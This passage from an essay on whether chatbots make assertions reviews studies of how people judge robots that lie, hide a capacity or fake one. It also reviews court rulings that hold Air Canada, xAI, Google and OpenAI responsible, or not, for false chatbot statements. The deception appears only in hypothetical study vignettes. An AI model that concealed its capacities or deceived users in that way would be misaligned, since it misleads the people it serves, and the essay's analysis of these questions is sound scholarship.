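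Lying, as Coleman and Kay's participants understood it, depends mainly on what the speaker believes, and treating a chatbot as if it had beliefs does not give it any. This counts against the idea that a machine might make assertions once enough people treat it as a speaker, just as a banknote is money because people treat it as money. People's reactions matter more on Butlin and Viebahn's account, since listeners can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of its credibility. But people blaming a machine doesn't show that blame is bad for it.

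People are also inconsistent about machines. Kneer cites a study of moral dilemmas in which people thought it more wrong for a human than for a robot to sacrifice one person to save four. In a study he ran with Elzė Mikalonytė, people accepted a robot's painting as art but were unwilling to say that the robot had wanted to make a painting. He recommends repeating his own experiment with other stories and with real robots.

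In a later experiment, described in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, 498 people each read about a robot that either lied, hid a capacity or internal state it had, or gave signs of one it lacked. People judged the hiding to be the most deceptive and approved of it least. They also said whether they thought anyone else was involved in the deception, which Kneer did not ask. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) concerns whether users prefer rote, empathic or explanatory apologies from chatbots. Such preferences are poor evidence of blame, since someone can prefer a polite error message to a blunt one without thinking the machine has wronged them.

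Kneer thinks it matters little in practice whether robots have intentions in a philosopher's sense, because people's ordinary ideas determine how they treat robots. This is reasonable as a prediction, but he also warns that people who blame a robot for lying may put too little blame on whoever uses it to deceive. He reports that he and M. T. Stuart have found this in experiments.

### Whose statement it was

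Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer in a dispute over a refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt visited the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the website's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

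Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. It found negligent misrepresentation, which roughly means carelessly giving someone false information that the person reasonably relies on and is harmed by relying on, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

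German courts have also held companies responsible for what their systems produce. In August 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a user of the social network X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which denied receiving any. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that Campact then obtained a temporary injunction against xAI.

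In the order, LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court treated the claim as untrue because xAI had offered nothing to support it. The court held that xAI had to answer for the posts as operator of Grok's account, and that it had "at any rate" made them its own by presenting them there. A newspaper can similarly adopt a reader's letter as its own view. The words "at any rate" leave open whether the posts were xAI's statements from the start.

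A Munich court went further in LG München I (2026), a case about the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. When users typed a certain publisher's name, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then answered yes, stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, and advised customers not to pay unjustified demands. It had apparently confused the publisher and a related company with other businesses.

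Google argued that it only displayed information from other people's websites. The court disagreed, because the overview worded and arranged its answer in its own way and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It held that these were Google's own statements, since only Google could influence the system and its algorithms. It added that the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims. If Google were not responsible either, the publishers might have nobody to sue. This is a practical version of the responsibility gap. The court granted most of the injunction in May 2026. Google is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

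American law contains a similar distinction. Under Section 230, a federal statute, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Eugene Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) that this protects ordinary search results but not AI Overviews, because a company whose program produces an accusation found nowhere in its sources has helped to create it. The argument seems strongest in that situation. It is less clear what should happen when an overview accurately summarises a false page.

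### Warnings and links

Companies often warn users that a chatbot may make mistakes, but such a warning does not by itself turn the chatbot's answers into something weaker than assertions. Someone who says "I'm often wrong about these things, but the bridge is open" has still asserted that the bridge is open. A warning that applies equally to every answer also doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt.

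The Munich court took a similar view. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to blindly trust information from an AI. The court replied that people are generally liable for a false statement even if others could find out that it is false through further research. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline that makes a complete claim by itself. The newspaper can be liable for such a headline even if some readers never turn to the article. The court added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links anyway.

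Air Canada made a comparable argument, pointing out that the chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The Hamburg court thought users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok had described them as based on facts, and this counted against xAI.

The American case of Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, had the opposite outcome. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an organisation both men were connected to. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he gave it. After further requests, it falsely told him that the suit accused Walters of embezzlement. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that this was untrue, and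 never published it.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him without a trial. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a statement is defamatory under Georgia law only if people could reasonably take it to describe actual facts about the plaintiff. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have done so. Riehl had seen the warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and knew that the lawsuit he had asked it about was more recent than the model's information.

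Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, observes that if such warnings are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is little point in bringing one. But the ruling need not mean that warnings alone are enough, because Riehl had several other reasons to doubt what ChatGPT told him. A first-time user who asked about an older lawsuit would have had only the warnings as a reason for doubt.

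A lawsuit in Minnesota may test this, because people who saw the statement allegedly believed it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, and four of its officers sued Google in March 2025. They allege that Google's AI Overview and search suggestions falsely indicated that the state's attorney general had sued the company, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025). PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports a further allegation, that customers cancelled contracts and told Wolf River it was because of what they found on Google. If Wolf River can prove this, Google will find it harder to argue that readers didn't take the statement as fact.

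Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google also failed to end a suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, over false statements made by an AI system. The decision requires Google to defend itself but does not find it liable.

### What the courts needed to know about training

None of these decisions required the court to work out how training had produced the false statement. What the court needed to know about the system depended mainly on whether the company could be liable without having been careless.

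| Dispute | Did carelessness matter? | What the court considered about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt and Air Canada | Yes | Only what the chatbot had told Moffatt |
| Walters and OpenAI | Yes | Expert evidence of efforts to reduce false answers |
| Campact and xAI | No | That an AI wrote the posts, and how it described itself |
| Publishers and Google | No | That Google controlled the algorithms and could check overviews against their sources |

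The German cases were about stopping a false statement, and the Munich court explains that a claim for an injunction does not depend on fault. So Google could not avoid the injunction by showing that it had trained its model carefully. The court considered whether Google had to check an overview only after someone complained, but it did not need to decide because the publishers had complained. To check, Google would only have had to compare the overview with the linked pages, which a company can do even if it cannot trace how its model arrived at a statement.

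In the Georgia case, Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew the model would sometimes invent things. The court answered that this reasoning would make AI developers liable for every error, however hard they had tried to prevent errors. Under Georgia defamation law, knowing that some answers will be wrong does not by itself amount to negligence, though it may be a good reason to make a company pay damages.

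Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to avoid such errors, and Walters did not try to rebut this. The same evidence counted against a finding of actual malice, which in American law means publishing a statement knowing it is false or not caring whether it is. The court regarded Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice to win. The court also rejected his claim because he admitted that he had suffered no actual harm.

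Secrecy about training can therefore help a company when the plaintiff has to prove carelessness. Another problem, Goldman points out, is that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard and will nearly always meet it. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, but the tribunal still found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. It did not identify any precaution the airline should have taken, and its reasons mostly concern why Moffatt was entitled to trust the answer. This comes close to holding the airline liable simply because the answer was wrong.

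A court deciding a negligence case could distinguish between the company that trained its model against an expert answer key and the one that reached identical weights by rewarding the approval of ignorant raters. If both models produced the same libel, a German court could forbid both companies to repeat it without asking how they had trained the models. An American court might find that only the company with the ignorant raters had been negligent, but it would be treating the training as evidence of the company's conduct, not as the source of the answer's function.

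### Liability without assertion

The Munich court called the overview Google's own statement, but its ruling does not prove that, as proxy accounts of assertion would suggest, Google asserted the falsehood through its software. The court's reasons included Google's control over the system and the risk of leaving the publishers without protection. These are good reasons to make Google responsible, and they would be equally good if the overview were not an assertion by anyone. Responsibility can arise without any assertion, as when the owner of a pond has to stop it flooding a neighbour's garden.

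The Munich court also did not have to find that Google or its model meant anything. Under German law, a statement means what an unbiased and reasonable audience would take it to mean, whatever the speaker intended. This resembles the "ersatz meaning" that Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept readers can give to a chatbot's words. Even if they are right that the words have no meaning of their own, readers may still avoid the publisher, which would then lose business.

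A later passage of the ruling shows that a company's own statement, in the legal sense, can differ greatly from an ordinary assertion. The court had to weigh Google's right to express opinions against the publishers' interests. It gave the right less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion, which did not express anyone's conviction. The overview was therefore Google's own statement for the purposes of liability, but not the expression of anyone's belief. These conclusions are compatible in law, but some philosophers think that an asserter must at least present herself as believing what she says, and it is unclear who did so here.

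OpenAI's escape from liability also does not show that no one made an assertion. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that OpenAI had argued that ChatGPT's output did not count as publication. None of the court's three grounds for rejecting Walters's claim depended on this argument. The court compared OpenAI with a reasonable publisher without needing to decide whether OpenAI, ChatGPT or nobody had accused Walters of embezzlement. Its conclusion about defamatory meaning concerned what a reader like Riehl would have believed, but a speaker can assert something that the listener does not believe, as when a notorious liar tells a sceptical journalist that Walters stole money.
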